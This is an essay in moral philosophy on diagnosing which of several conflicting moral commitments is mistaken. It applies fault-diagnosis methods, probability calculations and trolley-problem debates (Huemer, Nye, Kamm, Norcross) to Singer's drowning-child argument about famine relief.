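| (e) and (f), each | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The second conflict doesn't involve (a) or (c), but it makes them less suspect than they were after the first, because the error in (b) now accounts for both conflicts.

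These figures treat the four unstated premises as certain. If each of them also has a 0.1 chance of being wrong, the first conflict has seven possible sources and raises the chance that (b) is wrong to only 0.19. The second conflict raises it to about 0.56. Someone who leaves premises off the list will therefore overestimate the chance that the listed commitments are wrong.

The starting probabilities matter at least as much. Belief (d), that our only duty to strangers is not to harm them, conflicts with (a). Suppose the only other conflict is among (a), (b) and (c). If every commitment starts with a 0.1 chance of being wrong, the chance that (a) is wrong rises to 0.85, and the person should conclude that it is probably fine to let the child drown. If (a) starts at 0.001 instead, because hardly anything could persuade them that it is wrong, the chance rises only to 0.05. De Kleer and Williams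 could get failure rates from the manufacturer or by observation. Nobody keeps failure records for moral judgments, so the person has to estimate how far to trust each one, much as they do for the entrenchment ranking.

A person who overlooks a conflict is left with too many commitments to consider giving up, but the one at fault is still among them. De Kleer and Williams make this point about their own program. Overlooking a possible repair is worse, because it may be the right one. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson (1989) found that Reiter's published procedure could miss diagnoses under certain conditions, and they supplied a corrected procedure with a proof.

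De Kleer and Williams also worked out how to choose the next test. In their example, a circuit of three multipliers and two adders outputs 10 instead of 12. The two parts most likely to be faulty are a multiplier and the adder it feeds, so the best next step is to measure the value passing between them, the only measurement that can distinguish between the two. A donor who mainly suspects either (b) or the premise about success should likewise read about what aid achieves, because another story about a drowning child won't help them decide between them.

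### Errors with a shared cause

All of this depends on the errors being independent. Huemer gives the example of a detective who separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two of them report the same licence number for the getaway car, and the other four report four different numbers. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the detective can still trust the number that two of them agree on. Huemer puts the chance of two witnesses picking the same wrong number at random at about one in 145 million. If the two had talked beforehand, their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

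Huemer uses the example to answer the philosopher Sharon Street, who argued that testing our starting value judgments against one another won't bring us closer to the truth if most of them are contaminated. He replies that accurate judgments tend to fit together, while inaccurate ones mostly fit neither the accurate ones nor each other. But he also thinks biases skew judgments in particular directions. Judgments skewed in the same direction can fit together very well, so the largest coherent group may be the one with the strongest common bias.

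The calculation for (b) changes a great deal if the other commitments share a cause. Suppose, as an extreme case, that (a), (c), (e) and (f) all come from one source. There is a 0.1 chance that the source is bad and all four are wrong, and otherwise all four are right. Each still has a 0.1 chance of being wrong, but the first conflict now has only two possible explanations, an error in (b) or a bad source. The chance that (b) is wrong is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.53. The second conflict has the same two explanations, so the chance stays at 0.53, even after ten more conflicts of the same kind.

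Several biased judgments can make a sound one look wrong. Imagine someone in a slave-owning society who has come to believe that nobody may own another person. They also believe that a master may sell a slave's child, that a runaway wrongs his owner, that courts should send runaways back, and that anyone who hides one is a thief. All four of these beliefs conflict with the belief about ownership, so dropping that one belief would resolve every conflict. Say that, before considering the conflicts, the belief about ownership has a 0.1 chance of being wrong and each of the others has a 0.3 chance. If the errors were independent, the four conflicts would raise the chance that the belief about ownership is wrong to 0.93. But if the other four beliefs come from the same upbringing and the same interest in keeping slaves, and are either all right or all wrong, the chance is only 0.27. The person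 should keep the belief about ownership and give up the other four, although this takes four changes instead of one.

Reiter's system can represent such cases, since an engineer can state in a device's description that a fault in one component causes a fault in another. The person in the example could also add a line to their list: "my judgments about slaves are not distorted by the interests of slave owners." Each of the four conflicts then has the same two main suspects, this line and the belief about ownership, so counting the conflicts no longer gives a reason to prefer one over the other. But someone has to know that the common cause exists and estimate how likely it is. De Kleer and Williams said that extending their method to dependent faults would take a very large amount of data, even for circuits.

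Several judgments in the dispute about famine may have a common cause. Well-off people have the same interest in (d) as in (b). Huemer adds that anyone who stops distinguishing killing from letting die may feel obliged to give a great deal to the poor, so belief in that distinction serves the same interest. A person who cites all three judgments against Singer may be treating one bias as three independent pieces of evidence. An overseer who relies on agreement among several AI assistants could make the same error if they all learned one mistake in training. Finding the bias would be a reason to rely less on the three judgments, though it wouldn't show that any of them is false.

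## Weighing general principles against judgments about cases

Every method of locating an error requires an estimate of how much to trust each commitment. The calculation for overlapping conflicts used the same estimate for all of them, but few people trust (a), (b) and (c) equally. Suppose someone's credences (degrees of confidence from 0 to 1) are 0.95 in (a), 0.7 in (b) and 0.8 in (c). Suppose also that they settled on these numbers before noticing the conflict, that their errors are independent, and that the four unstated premises are true.

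The chance that all three commitments are right is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.532. The conflict rules that out, and the remaining cases have a total probability of 0.468. The new credence in (b) is 0.7 minus 0.532, divided by 0.468, or 0.36. The same steps give 0.89 for (a) and 0.57 for (c). If this person must drop one commitment, it should be (b), which now has the lowest credence.

Giving up (b) is the best available revision, but the person who does so is still slightly more likely than not to have kept a false commitment or given up a true one. The chance that only (b) is wrong is 0.49, compared with 0.28 for only (c), 0.06 for only (a), and 0.17 for at least two of the three.

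If the credence in (c) had started at 0.65 instead of 0.8, (b) would end at 0.47 and (c) at 0.38, so the person should drop (c). With a single conflict and independent errors, the conflict lowers all the credences but doesn't change their order, so the commitment a person trusted least beforehand is still the one they trust least afterwards. Which commitment to drop therefore depends on whether (c) starts above or below 0.7, and few people could say with any assurance whether their own credence is above or below that. It would help to know whether general claims like (c) usually deserve more or less trust than judgments like (a) and (b).

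### Reasons to trust principles more

In early work, Singer proposed setting aside all our particular moral judgments, on the assumption that they probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, or customs that helped groups survive in conditions long past. McMahan quotes this proposal in *Moral Intuition* (2013) as an example of a view he opposes. Three decades after his proposal, Singer argued in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) that research in evolutionary psychology and neuroscience matters for ethics, where the standard objection to a theory is that it clashes with common intuitions.

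Singer's main example was a pair of cases about a runaway trolley. Most people think it is permissible to switch the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five, but wrong to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. He thought evolution explained the reluctance to push. The judgment that five deaths are worse than one seemed different to him, perhaps a "rational" intuition like the axioms on which the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick based his utilitarianism.

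Lenman (2015), in *Scepticism about Intuition*, replies that Singer relies on intuition as much as his opponents do but gives his own intuitions a more flattering name. Evolution may explain general benevolence too, since helping people indiscriminately can improve one's reputation and would have been little burden to our ancestors if they seldom met outsiders. Lenman also takes up the philosopher Selim Berker's point that anyone who dismisses a reaction because it responds to how close and personal a harm is must already believe that closeness doesn't matter morally. That belief is a general moral claim much like (c), and no experiment can establish it.

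Huemer makes a more selective case, granting sceptics four grounds for doubting intuitions. First, intuitions conflict with one another, as (a), (b) and (c) do. Second, they vary with culture. One anthropological survey he cites counted 1,045 societies that practised polygamy at least occasionally and 186 that were exclusively monogamous, which suggests that people's reactions to polygamy depend largely on where they were born. Third, some intuitions look like products of natural selection. A belief that parents must feed their own children would spread whether or not it was true, since children who are fed survive. Evolution gives us no such reason to distrust our eyes, because seeing tigers only helps an animal if there are tigers there. Fourth, interests and emotions distort judgment, which is why courts don't let a defendant's relatives serve on the jury.

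Huemer distinguishes evidence against a claim from evidence that undermines a person's reason for believing it, which epistemologists call an undercutting defeater. He does not conclude that these intuitions are false. Someone who learns that their disapproval of incest comes from biological or cultural programming has less reason to rely on that disapproval, but hasn't learned anything in favour of incest.

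These doubts affect some intuitions more than others. Huemer compares "killing deformed human infants is acceptable" with "a being has a right to something only if it can desire that thing". The second sentence also has implications for infants, but few people feel much on reading it. Evolution is unlikely to have given us views about such abstract matters, since our ancestors probably did little abstract reasoning. Cultures also have clearer rules about whom one may marry than about what gives a being rights.

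Abstract claims can mislead too, because people test them against whatever examples come to mind. For example, the claim that an effect would not have happened without its cause seems obvious, but it fails when two assassins fire at the same man and the faster bullet kills him a moment before the other would have. The faster bullet caused his death, but he would have died without it. Huemer thinks principles of intermediate generality, such as "adultery is wrong", have both problems because they are concrete enough to attract bias and general enough to have exceptions that people forget. (b) seems to be one of these principles, since it covers a whole class of refusals, and people who accept it are probably picturing an ordinary appeal for money.

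Huemer has most confidence in what he calls formal intuitions, which limit how moral claims can fit together but don't imply that anything in particular is good or bad. One is transitivity, the rule that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is also better than the third. This rule favours nobody's interests or culture. When a philosopher offers a counterexample to it, people call the case a paradox, whereas they simply gave up the claim about causes after hearing about the assassins. He takes this as a sign that we understand why transitivity must hold and haven't merely generalised from familiar cases.

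### What a formal principle can overrule

Huemer illustrates how a formal principle might defeat a common moral judgment. Most people think it would be wrong to run over a child in the road in order to get two dying passengers to hospital in time. This suggests a rule that certain ways of harming a person are wrong even when they produce a slightly greater benefit for others. Now imagine two acts:

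| Act | Effect on the first person | Effect on the second person |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | −1 | +2 |
| A₂ | +2 | −1 |
| Both | +1 | +1 |

If the harms are of the prohibited kind, A₁ and A₂ are each wrong under the rule. Doing both makes each person better off, so it seems permissible. But one of Huemer's formal principles holds that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both. So the rule against harming, the formal principle and the judgment that doing both is permissible can't all be right.

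The example can also be turned against the formal principle. A doctor has two drugs, each poisonous alone and curative together. Giving either alone would be wrong, but giving both is right. Huemer later rewords the principle to require that B be wrong *given that one does A*. The doctor's case is then no longer an exception, because the second drug is harmless once the patient has had the first. But the new wording also helps a defender of the rule against harming, who can say that A₂ stops being the prohibited kind of harm if one also does A₁. Huemer mentions this reply and leaves it open. So even a principle chosen for its freedom from bias needed a correction, and the corrected version leaves more of the dispute unresolved.

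Most philosophers abandoned the theory that knowledge is justified true belief because of odd cases. In one, someone glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Their belief is true and justified, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge. The philosopher Brian Weatherson argued that the theory may be right anyway, and the intuition about the clock wrong, if the theory is simple, fits most cases and picks out something important. Singer's rule about preventing very bad things is also simple and important, but it conflicts with judgments about what most well-off people do with their money every week, so it's harder to call the exceptions odd.

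### Marking down the biased judgments

Huemer advises giving less weight to intuitions that only one culture shares, that promote reproductive success or that favour the person who has them, and looking for a large body of intuitions that fit together. Of the three commitments, only (b) favours well-off people, so they should trust it less. If they lower their initial credence in it from 0.7 to 0.4, their final credence is only 0.14.

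But (a) is suspect too. In discussing Singer's qualified defence of infanticide, Huemer endorses the suggestion that evolved protectiveness and the sight of small, helpless faces distort our judgment about killing babies. The child in the pond is also small and helpless. Howard Nye (2015), in *The Palgrave Handbook of Philosophical Methods* (ed. Chris Daly), argues that emotion very likely strengthens our reaction to the pond and is missing when an appeal arrives by post, so if we discarded every intuition that emotion had influenced, we would presumably throw out (a) and keep (b).

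| Reason for the starting credences | Start: (a), (b), (c) | After the conflict: (a), (b), (c) | Likeliest to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.95, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.89, 0.36, 0.57 | (b) |
| Less trust in the general claim | 0.95, 0.70, 0.65 | 0.91, 0.47, 0.38 | (c) |
| (b) lowered for self-interest | 0.95, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.93, 0.14, 0.71 | (b) |
| (a) lowered for emotion | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 | (a) |

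Nye, following the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, points out that emotion often draws our attention to facts we would otherwise neglect, such as that children will die if we keep our luxuries. To tell whether an emotion is distorting a judgment or informing it, we need a view about which facts ought to matter, which Nye thinks only defensible principles can supply. He makes the same point about the origins of moral beliefs in general. Christianity may have given Western societies their horror of infanticide, but it probably contributed as much to their belief that slavery is wrong.

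### Reasons to trust case judgments more

In a later restatement of his argument, Huemer says that on some days he feels sympathetic to the case for utilitarianism, until he remembers cases like the doctor who kills a healthy patient for his organs. He is more confident that the killing is wrong than he is in utilitarianism, which permits it.

Someone can reject an argument against their judgment about a case because they are more confident in the judgment than in the argument's premises. The usual model for this reply is G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher of the early twentieth century. He said he was more certain that he knew there was a pencil in his hand than he was of any assumption behind Bertrand Russell's argument that he could not know it. The reply is reasonable if the confidence is well founded, but giving it doesn't show that the confidence is well founded, since a slaveholder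 could have said the same about his right to own people.

McMahan argues that when a moral theory conflicts with a compelling judgment about a case, the theory seldom has enough authority to make giving up the judgment rationally required. People let physics overturn common sense because physical theories predict events and give us control over nature. Moral theories do neither, and philosophers don't agree on what would justify one. He notes that philosophers already reason in line with this view. R. M. Hare defended a version of the Golden Rule on which we should do to others what we are glad they did to us, and the rule seemed to count against childlessness as well as abortion. Philosophers responded by asking whether it matters that a possible person would have been glad to exist, not by checking the foundations of Hare's theory.

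McMahan also observes that people agree more about cases than about principles. Students from very different religions and cultures often give the same answers to trolley problems, and philosophers from rival schools differ less in their verdicts than in their theories. Agreement can have a bad source. Singer attributes it to a shared evolutionary history, and McMahan says that most white people in the American South before the Civil War found slavery obviously justified. But he doubts that evolution explains everything, because it's hard to find a reproductive advantage in opposing slavery or in believing that we have demanding duties to poor people abroad. The last example supports Singer's conclusion about famine, although McMahan uses it to defend the intuitions that Singer wanted to forget.

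### Why general claims have more ways to be false

A universal principle is false if any verdict that follows from it is false, so it can't be more probable than the least probable of those verdicts. If a principle implies verdicts in twenty cases, each with a 0.99 chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is about 0.82. Errors usually aren't independent, because verdicts with a common rationale tend to be right or wrong together, so the actual chance could be higher, up to 0.99.

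People often fail to notice that a general claim can't be more probable than a particular claim it implies. Lenman adapts an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Told only that a man belongs to a ramblers' association, many people would think it likelier that he is a philosopher who goes for regular country walks than that he is a philosopher. That's impossible, because everyone in the first group is also in the second. A principle can mislead in the same way, because the reason it gives makes its verdicts seem natural. Nye finds "the fact that an act would harm someone is a moral reason against it", other things being equal, more plausible than the same claim about enslaving one particular man. If "plausible" means "probable", this can't be right. If someone accepts the general claim but hesitates over the particular one, it is sensible to conclude that they have underrated the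 particular one.

This limit protects (b) less than it seems to. Singer's argument needs only one instance of (c), that the difference in conspicuousness between the child in the pond and a starving child abroad makes no moral difference. This narrower claim is at least as probable as (c) and conflicts with (a) and (b) just as much. So someone who gives up (c) because conspicuousness might matter in some unusual case they haven't thought of still has the conflict. If their credence in the narrower claim is 0.85, their credence in (b) falls to 0.31, a larger drop than before.

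### Doing without principles

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, doubts that we need general principles. He holds that a feature that counts in favour of one act may count for nothing or against another, depending on what else is true, so no list of what matters can hold without exception. A person improves their moral judgment by considering many similar cases. For a particularist, (c) is the wrong kind of claim to rely on, because conspicuousness might matter at the pond and nowhere else.

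Nye objects that comparing more cases doesn't always show which judgment to change. He imagines a slaveholder who beats an enslaved woman named Mildred and thinks it matters less because she is slow-witted. Yet the slaveholder doesn't think that his own daughter's being less clever than Isaac Newton would give Newton any less reason not to beat her. Comparing the cases might persuade him that something is wrong, but he could conclude that he is being soft on his daughter. Asking the general question, whether intelligence by itself affects how bad it is to cause someone pain, shows him that he should give up his judgment about Mildred. Nye adds that Dancy's arguments don't rule out principles that hold "other things being equal", and moral philosophers often use principles of that sort. (c) can be read as one of them.

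Frances Kamm derives her principles from her verdicts on many invented cases. Nye reports that this leads her to hold that physical distance in itself affects our duty to help. She explains this partly by saying that we are located beings who see the world from where we stand. Nye replies that a slaveholder could say something equally vague about persons being coloured beings. That is a fair objection to her explanation, but not a reason to ignore the cases. Nye himself agrees with Kamm that we may not know what the best principles are until we have looked at what many cases suggest.

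Shelly Kagan is more doubtful about cases. We trust our eyes partly because we can fit most of what we see into a good theory of the physical world, and Kagan argues that so far we have no comparable reason to trust our intuitions about cases. This doubt seems to apply to principles too, since nobody has a good account of how we detect true ones either. In *Intuitions about Cases and Principles* (2018), a thesis that Nye supervised, Galan Tames argues that both kinds of intuition should start with equal weight, because both can seem equally plausible and we have no reason at the outset to think that case judgments are systematically unreliable. He also notes that there is no sharp line between the two, because we can always narrow a principle or widen a case. Equal weight seems the right default, but it won't decide between (b) and (c) if they start out equally plausible.

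### Whether the principle's support came from cases

A person can believe (c) for two different reasons. They may have thought of several people in need, noticed that being out of sight made no difference in any of these cases, and generalised. Or the claim itself may strike them as right, because they can't see how being noticeable could affect what a suffering person is owed. The online essay *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* makes this distinction about the Pareto principle, which says that if one option is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, it is better overall. A person who finds this intuitive may be predicting that they would agree with it in each case, or may find the principle itself compelling.

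If a person accepts a principle because it predicts their judgments about cases, a counterexample is a failed prediction. A principle that fits ten cases and has one genuine exception may still be a good rule of thumb, but it is false as a universal claim, and the person should also wonder whether the ten cases were a fair sample. They also can't use the principle to dismiss all judgments about cases. If Singer were right that all such judgments are worthless, the ten that supported (c) would be worthless too.

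McMahan's view falls between the two. He thinks general principles are more basic than our judgments about cases and explain why the true judgments are true, but that we can discover the principles only by working back from cases, much as linguists work out a grammar from what speakers say. He also thinks we aren't entitled to much confidence in a substantive principle until we know what it implies. On this view, a clash with (b) is evidence against (c), and the strength of that evidence depends on how reliable (b) is.

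Nye thinks principles have to be plausible in their own right, and that cases are useful for suggesting principles and making clear what they mean. On his view, a conflict with a judgment about a case is never enough to reject a principle. His example of a case that clarifies a principle starts with the belief that nobody has to do more merely because others aren't doing their fair share. Suppose two children are drowning, one near you and one near a stranger, who walks off. You have saved the first and ruined $200 shoes, and saving the second would ruin a $200 jacket. The belief implies that you may leave, and Nye thinks that once we see this, the belief itself looks petty. By contrast, learning that Singer's rule requires us to give money away doesn't make the rule look any worse, so our reluctance is probably self-serving.

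This test is useful but not neutral. A critic of Singer may say that the rule looks worse to them once they see how much it would demand of a person, and Nye cannot show that they are wrong about how it looks to them. Huemer's contrast between transitivity and the claim about causes gives a rough answer for (c). Most people who have thought about the pond and the famine together still find (c) plausible, so it hasn't lost its plausibility as the claim about causes did, but most of them still find (b) plausible too.

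### How steady the judgments are

Nye describes several experiments showing that judgments about cases can change when nothing relevant has changed. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people about a policy that would leave 200 out of 600 people alive. More of them chose it when the description said that 200 would be saved than when it said that 400 would die. In 2012 S. Matthew Liao and colleagues asked people whether it was permissible to divert a trolley towards one person whose body would stop it before it reached five others. Their answers depended on which similar cases they had just considered. Simone Schnall and colleagues reported in 2008 that people judged others' conduct more harshly near a bad smell or a dirty desk. The order in which cases are presented can affect philosophers' judgments too.

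Such results show that there is an error but not where it is. As Nye says, we know we shouldn't both accept and reject the same policy, but the experiment doesn't show whether to accept it. The results do set a minimum on the amount of error. If 70% of people approve of an act under one description and 50% approve under an equivalent one, then whatever the right answer is, the two error rates differ by twenty percentage points, so they average at least 10%. Finding no shift doesn't show that the judgments are right, because people can be consistently wrong.

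McMahan thinks such research helps his side, since a person who knows that a bad smell makes them vindictive can allow for it. Lenman replies that reflective equilibrium uses only considered judgments that survive scrutiny, which excludes unstable reactions. This is reasonable where scrutiny settles the matter, but with the trolley variant it may just leave a person with whichever answer they reached first.

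The lecture notes *Against Reflective Equilibrium?* argue more broadly that unreasoned moral judgments come from fast mental processes that give up accuracy for speed and work well enough in familiar situations. They compare building an ethical theory on these judgments to building physics on our everyday sense of how objects move. Rescuing a child drowning nearby is a familiar kind of situation, while sending money to save a stranger on another continent isn't, so (b) would be the weaker judgment. But the notes extend the argument to debatable principles, which undermines (c) as well. They also acknowledge that the evidence for these fast processes is disputed and that we can't yet say which situations count as unfamiliar.

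None of the experiments Nye lists varied the wording of a general moral principle to see whether people would still accept it, so principles may look more stable than they are. Lenman retells a scene from the television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister* in which a civil servant shows how a pollster can get the same man to support compulsory military service by first asking about teenage crime, and to oppose it by first asking about the danger of war. The scene is fiction, but the question concerns a general policy, and the effect is plausible.

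Defenders of principles also welcome some rewordings that change people's judgments. In Nye's example, a slaveholder thinks race is morally important until someone tells him that race amounts to skin colour, hair texture and ancestry, and then he finds his view hard to defend. Nye rightly calls this clarification, because the new description tells the man something he had overlooked. But a psychologist who saw only the two answers might record a framing effect. To tell clarification from a framing effect, we have to judge whether the new wording informs people or merely sways them.

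The same could happen with (c). "The conspicuousness of someone's suffering makes no moral difference to the duty to help" sounds right to most people. But (c) can also be worded this way: you have no stronger duty to help a man bleeding at your feet than to help one you have only read about, if you could help both equally well with the same sacrifice. Someone who gave (c) a probability of 0.8 in the first wording might well give it 0.65 in the second, which would make (c) more likely than (b) to be the mistake.

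## Looking for a distinction that keeps both commitments

Someone who finds (c) convincing in one wording and doubtful in another may want to rewrite it rather than choose between (b) and (c). They could say that conspicuousness makes no difference except when the person in need is right in front of them. The pond falls under the exception and the famine doesn't, so they can keep both (a) and (b). But anyone can resolve any conflict between a principle and a judgment by adding "except in cases like this one", so an exception is ad hoc if nothing supports it beyond the case it removes.

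Some exceptions are good, though. "Killing is wrong except in self-defence" is a better principle than "killing is wrong", and the reasons for the exception go beyond wanting to excuse a particular killer. The trolley cases show how hard it can be to tell a good exception from an ad hoc one, since philosophers have spent more than fifty years looking for a distinction that would keep two common verdicts about them.

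### Double effect and the loop

The principle that only the number of deaths matters conflicts with the verdicts that a person may turn the trolley towards one person to save five, but may not push the stranger off the footbridge. Dropping the principle is easy enough, but then a person needs to know what else matters.

The distinction between killing and letting die keeps only one of the two commitments. It explains why one may not push the stranger, since pushing kills one person while standing back only lets five die. But turning the trolley also kills someone, so on this distinction it would be wrong too.

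The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century, does better. It holds that a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. At the switch, the death is a side effect, because the five would still live if the one person jumped clear of the side track. On the footbridge, the plan works only if the trolley hits the stranger. The doctrine also forbids the doctor to kill a healthy patient for his organs, since the doctor needs the body.

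In 1985 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson changed the switch case so that the side track loops back to the main track. If the one person's body did not stop the trolley, it would come round and kill the five from the other direction. The five survive only because the trolley hits the one, so turning it is wrong under double effect. Thomson thought turning it was still permissible, because a little extra track could not make such a difference.

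This creates a new conflict set, and again we must choose what to give up. In *Off Her Trolley?*, a critical article on Frances Kamm's book *Intricate Ethics*, Norcross (2008) reports that Henry Richardson keeps a simple rule against harming some people as a means to helping others, and therefore thinks one may not turn the trolley in the loop. Kamm agrees with Thomson about the loop and looks for a better distinction. Liao and colleagues found that people's answers about the loop were unsteady, so it is a weak reason to abandon a doctrine that fits the other cases.

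### Kamm's refinements

Kamm advises readers to consider as many cases as they need and to rely on their own judgments rather than surveys. If a judgment conflicts with a simple principle, Kamm advises them not to dismiss it for that reason alone, but to assume that "a different principle can account for all of the judgments".

Her own principle starts from the original switch case. She argues that when nothing else threatens the five, their safety consists in the trolley's being elsewhere, which makes it the "noncausal flip side" of turning the trolley rather than a later effect. By contrast, the doctor's removal of the organs kills the healthy patient and has to cause the other five to recover. Roughly, her principle permits killing by a means whose flip side is the greater good, but not by a means that only causes that good.

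In the loop, turning the trolley does not by itself make the five safe. Kamm distinguishes two threats to them. The first is the trolley coming from one direction, which turning it removes. The second is the trolley coming from the other direction, which is a new threat because it exists only once someone has turned the trolley. On her account, the one person's death protects a good that turning the trolley had already achieved.

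She contrasts this with a case in which a deadly tractor is also heading for the five. If we turn the trolley, it will gently push one person into the tractor's path, and the collision will kill that person and stop the tractor. Kamm thinks it is wrong to turn the trolley here. The tractor threatened the five from the start, and stopping it requires that person's death.

### The complaint about epicycles

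Norcross compares this to Ptolemaic astronomy, in which astronomers kept adding epicycles (circles upon circles) to make the theory fit what they saw. He asks why the danger to the five should be defined as a trolley coming from a certain direction rather than a trolley moving at a certain speed. In his example, a very large man is about to cross the track, and we can speed up the trolley so that it hits him and stops. Norcross suggests that, by Kamm's reasoning, speeding it up removes the danger of a trolley at the old speed, and the man's death only deals with the new danger of a faster one. He suspects that most people who share her general outlook would object to killing the man.

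His best objection combines two of Kamm's cases. The turned trolley kills the person on the side track, as in the original case, and also severs his head, which rolls downhill and stops the tractor. This seems no worse than the original case, because the only change is that the head does some good after the man is dead. It also seems no better than the tractor case, because it can hardly matter whether the trolley pushes a whole man into the tractor's path or only his head. But she permits turning the trolley in the original case and forbids it in the tractor case.

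Kamm (2008), in *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics*, answered that speeding up the trolley helps the five only by making it hit the man. The case would be different if the extra speed also made the trolley jump over the five, because that would be an independent reason to speed it up. She added that her principle concerns the causal route an act needs in order to succeed, which may differ from the route events actually take. This is a good answer about the speeding trolley, but it also suggests that she would forbid turning the trolley when the plan needs the severed head. Norcross objects that this verdict allows us to decapitate someone only if doing so does no good.

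Kamm's defenders can say that if the moral facts are intricate, the true principle will be intricate too. Astronomers made their account of the solar system more complicated when they added Neptune, and they were right. Williamson (2023), who criticises much of philosophy for needless complexity, gives another example in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*. Around 1960 the logician Saul Kripke added possible worlds to the formal treatment of necessity and possibility, and they soon proved useful in linguistics, computer science and economics as well. Complexity alone therefore doesn't discredit a principle, but Neptune and possible worlds had support beyond the problems that prompted them. Four tests help to show whether a moral exception has such support.

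### Support from outside the rescued case

An exception needs some support besides the case that prompted it. Norman Daniels applied a stricter version of this test, his independence constraint, to the background theories in wide reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with someone who is convinced that nobody should be very badly off and adopts a principle of justice to match. They then claim further support from two theories, one that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices and another that nobody is responsible for their choices. But they accept the second theory only because of their original conviction, so the theories provide no support beyond that conviction.

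D. W. Haslett objected that the constraint encourages people to hold back some of their judgments so they can later present them as independent support. Carl Knight answered that a judgment which supports the principle counts as part of its original support, whether or not the person held it back. Michael DePaul thought the constraint was unnecessary, because someone who invents background beliefs to fit their judgments isn't following the method. He also thought that checking enough cases would expose principles that fit the known cases by accident. Margaret Holmgren suggested both applying the constraint and checking enough cases, which seems sensible.

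Knight's answer makes the constraint very strict. Suppose someone defends double effect by pointing out that forced labour and medical experiments without consent are also wrong because they use people. By his reasoning, these judgments cannot count as background support, because they also support the doctrine. An exception doesn't have to meet so strict a constraint. The judgments about forced labour and experiments don't depend on what one thinks about the footbridge case, so they are enough to show that the distinction isn't ad hoc.

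Defenders of (b) have more trouble passing the same test. Someone might say that we owe rescue in sudden emergencies but not in lasting poverty. A strong duty in emergencies has independent support, since everyone is safer among people who will pull them out of ponds. But to justify the exception, defenders of (b) also need a reason to think that refusing to help in a famine is a minor matter, and the safety argument doesn't provide one.

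### Verdicts on new cases

A good distinction should also give correct verdicts on cases that nobody used to build it. Scientists often hold back some data to test their theories in this way. In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers doubts that moral philosophers can do the same, because it isn't clear which judgments they should hold back or whether they have enough good ones to spare. However, they can invent new cases to test a distinction.

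Double effect has a mixed record. The doctrine goes back to Aquinas and wasn't designed for trolleys or transplants, yet it matches most people's verdicts on the switch, the footbridge and the organs. But Philippa Foot, who introduced the runaway trolley in a 1967 paper on abortion, described a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas whose fumes would kill another patient in a different room. That death would be a side effect, yet making the gas seems wrong.

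Kamm's principle conflicts with other people's judgments about one of her own cases. Suppose we have already turned a trolley away from five people and towards three, and only now can we turn it towards one. Kamm thinks this second turn is wrong, although we could permissibly have sent the trolley straight towards the one if one turn had been enough. Norcross says that everyone he has asked finds the second turn permissible, including many who agree with Kamm that consequences aren't all that matters. He also points out that her answer might depend on whether someone could tie two levers together. His students, colleagues and friends aren't a proper sample, but their judgments are probably a fairer test than Kamm's, because she may have come to see every case in terms of her principle.

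The exception for people right in front of us fails more quickly. A security guard might read in a message that a child is drowning in a pool on another floor, and be able to drain the pool by pressing a button. He can't see the child, but ignoring the message seems about as wrong as walking past the child in the pond.

### Applying the distinction where it is unwelcome

People who rely on a distinction should accept it when it goes against them. Someone who keeps (b) because only sudden emergencies create strict duties has to give when an earthquake destroys a distant city. If they then add that only nearby emergencies count, they are probably protecting their money. Richardson does better, since he applies his rule against using people even to the loop case, where Thomson, Kamm and Norcross all find the result wrong.

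Norcross describes a harder case for the rule against using people. A meteor will kill a great many people unless someone presses a launch button within seconds. Of the two scientists in the launch room, one is dead and the other unconscious. A general outside can throw in a grenade, which will push the dead man's body onto the button and kill the unconscious man. The unconscious man's death is a side effect, so the rule does not forbid throwing the grenade. Now suppose the device launches only if it detects no living person in the room, and the general does not know this. The death is now a means to saving everyone, so the rule forbids throwing the grenade, even though the act looks exactly the same to the general. A defender might say that permissibility depends on what the general knows or intends, but then someone who knows about the sensor must let the meteor strike.

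### The cost of an exception

Even a distinction that passes the other tests makes a principle longer. Statisticians use a method called minimum description length to decide when extra length is worthwhile. They choose the model that gives the shortest complete record of the data, counting both the model and the corrections for everything it gets wrong. They measure length in bits, each a single yes-or-no choice. We can apply this method by treating a person's moral judgments as the data and their principle as the model.

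Recording something that had probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. Suppose an exception takes 6 bits because it is picked from 64 equally likely candidates. If judgments are wrong 10% of the time, recording a judgment that agrees with the principle takes log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, and recording one that disagrees takes log₂(10), or 3.32 bits. An exception that turns a disagreement into an agreement therefore reduces the bits needed for that judgment by log₂(9), or about 3.2.

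Suppose a person has twenty judgments, one of which conflicts with their principle, and expects 10% of their judgments to be mistaken. Recording the judgments takes 6.2 bits if the principle has no exception. Adding an exception for the conflicting judgment reduces this to 3.0 bits, but the exception itself takes 6, for a total of 9.0. The person should therefore keep the simple principle and treat the judgment as a probable mistake. If the exception accounted for two of the twenty judgments, the total would be 9.4 bits without it and 9.0 with it, so adding it would be slightly better. At an error rate of 1%, each judgment the exception accounts for saves 6.6 bits, so one is enough to justify it.

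| Assumed error rate | Bits saved per rescued judgment | Judgments a 6-bit exception must rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 2 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 4 |
| 45% | 0.3 | 21 |

Two people can agree about every case and still disagree about whether to add the exception, because one of them trusts judgments about cases more than the other does.

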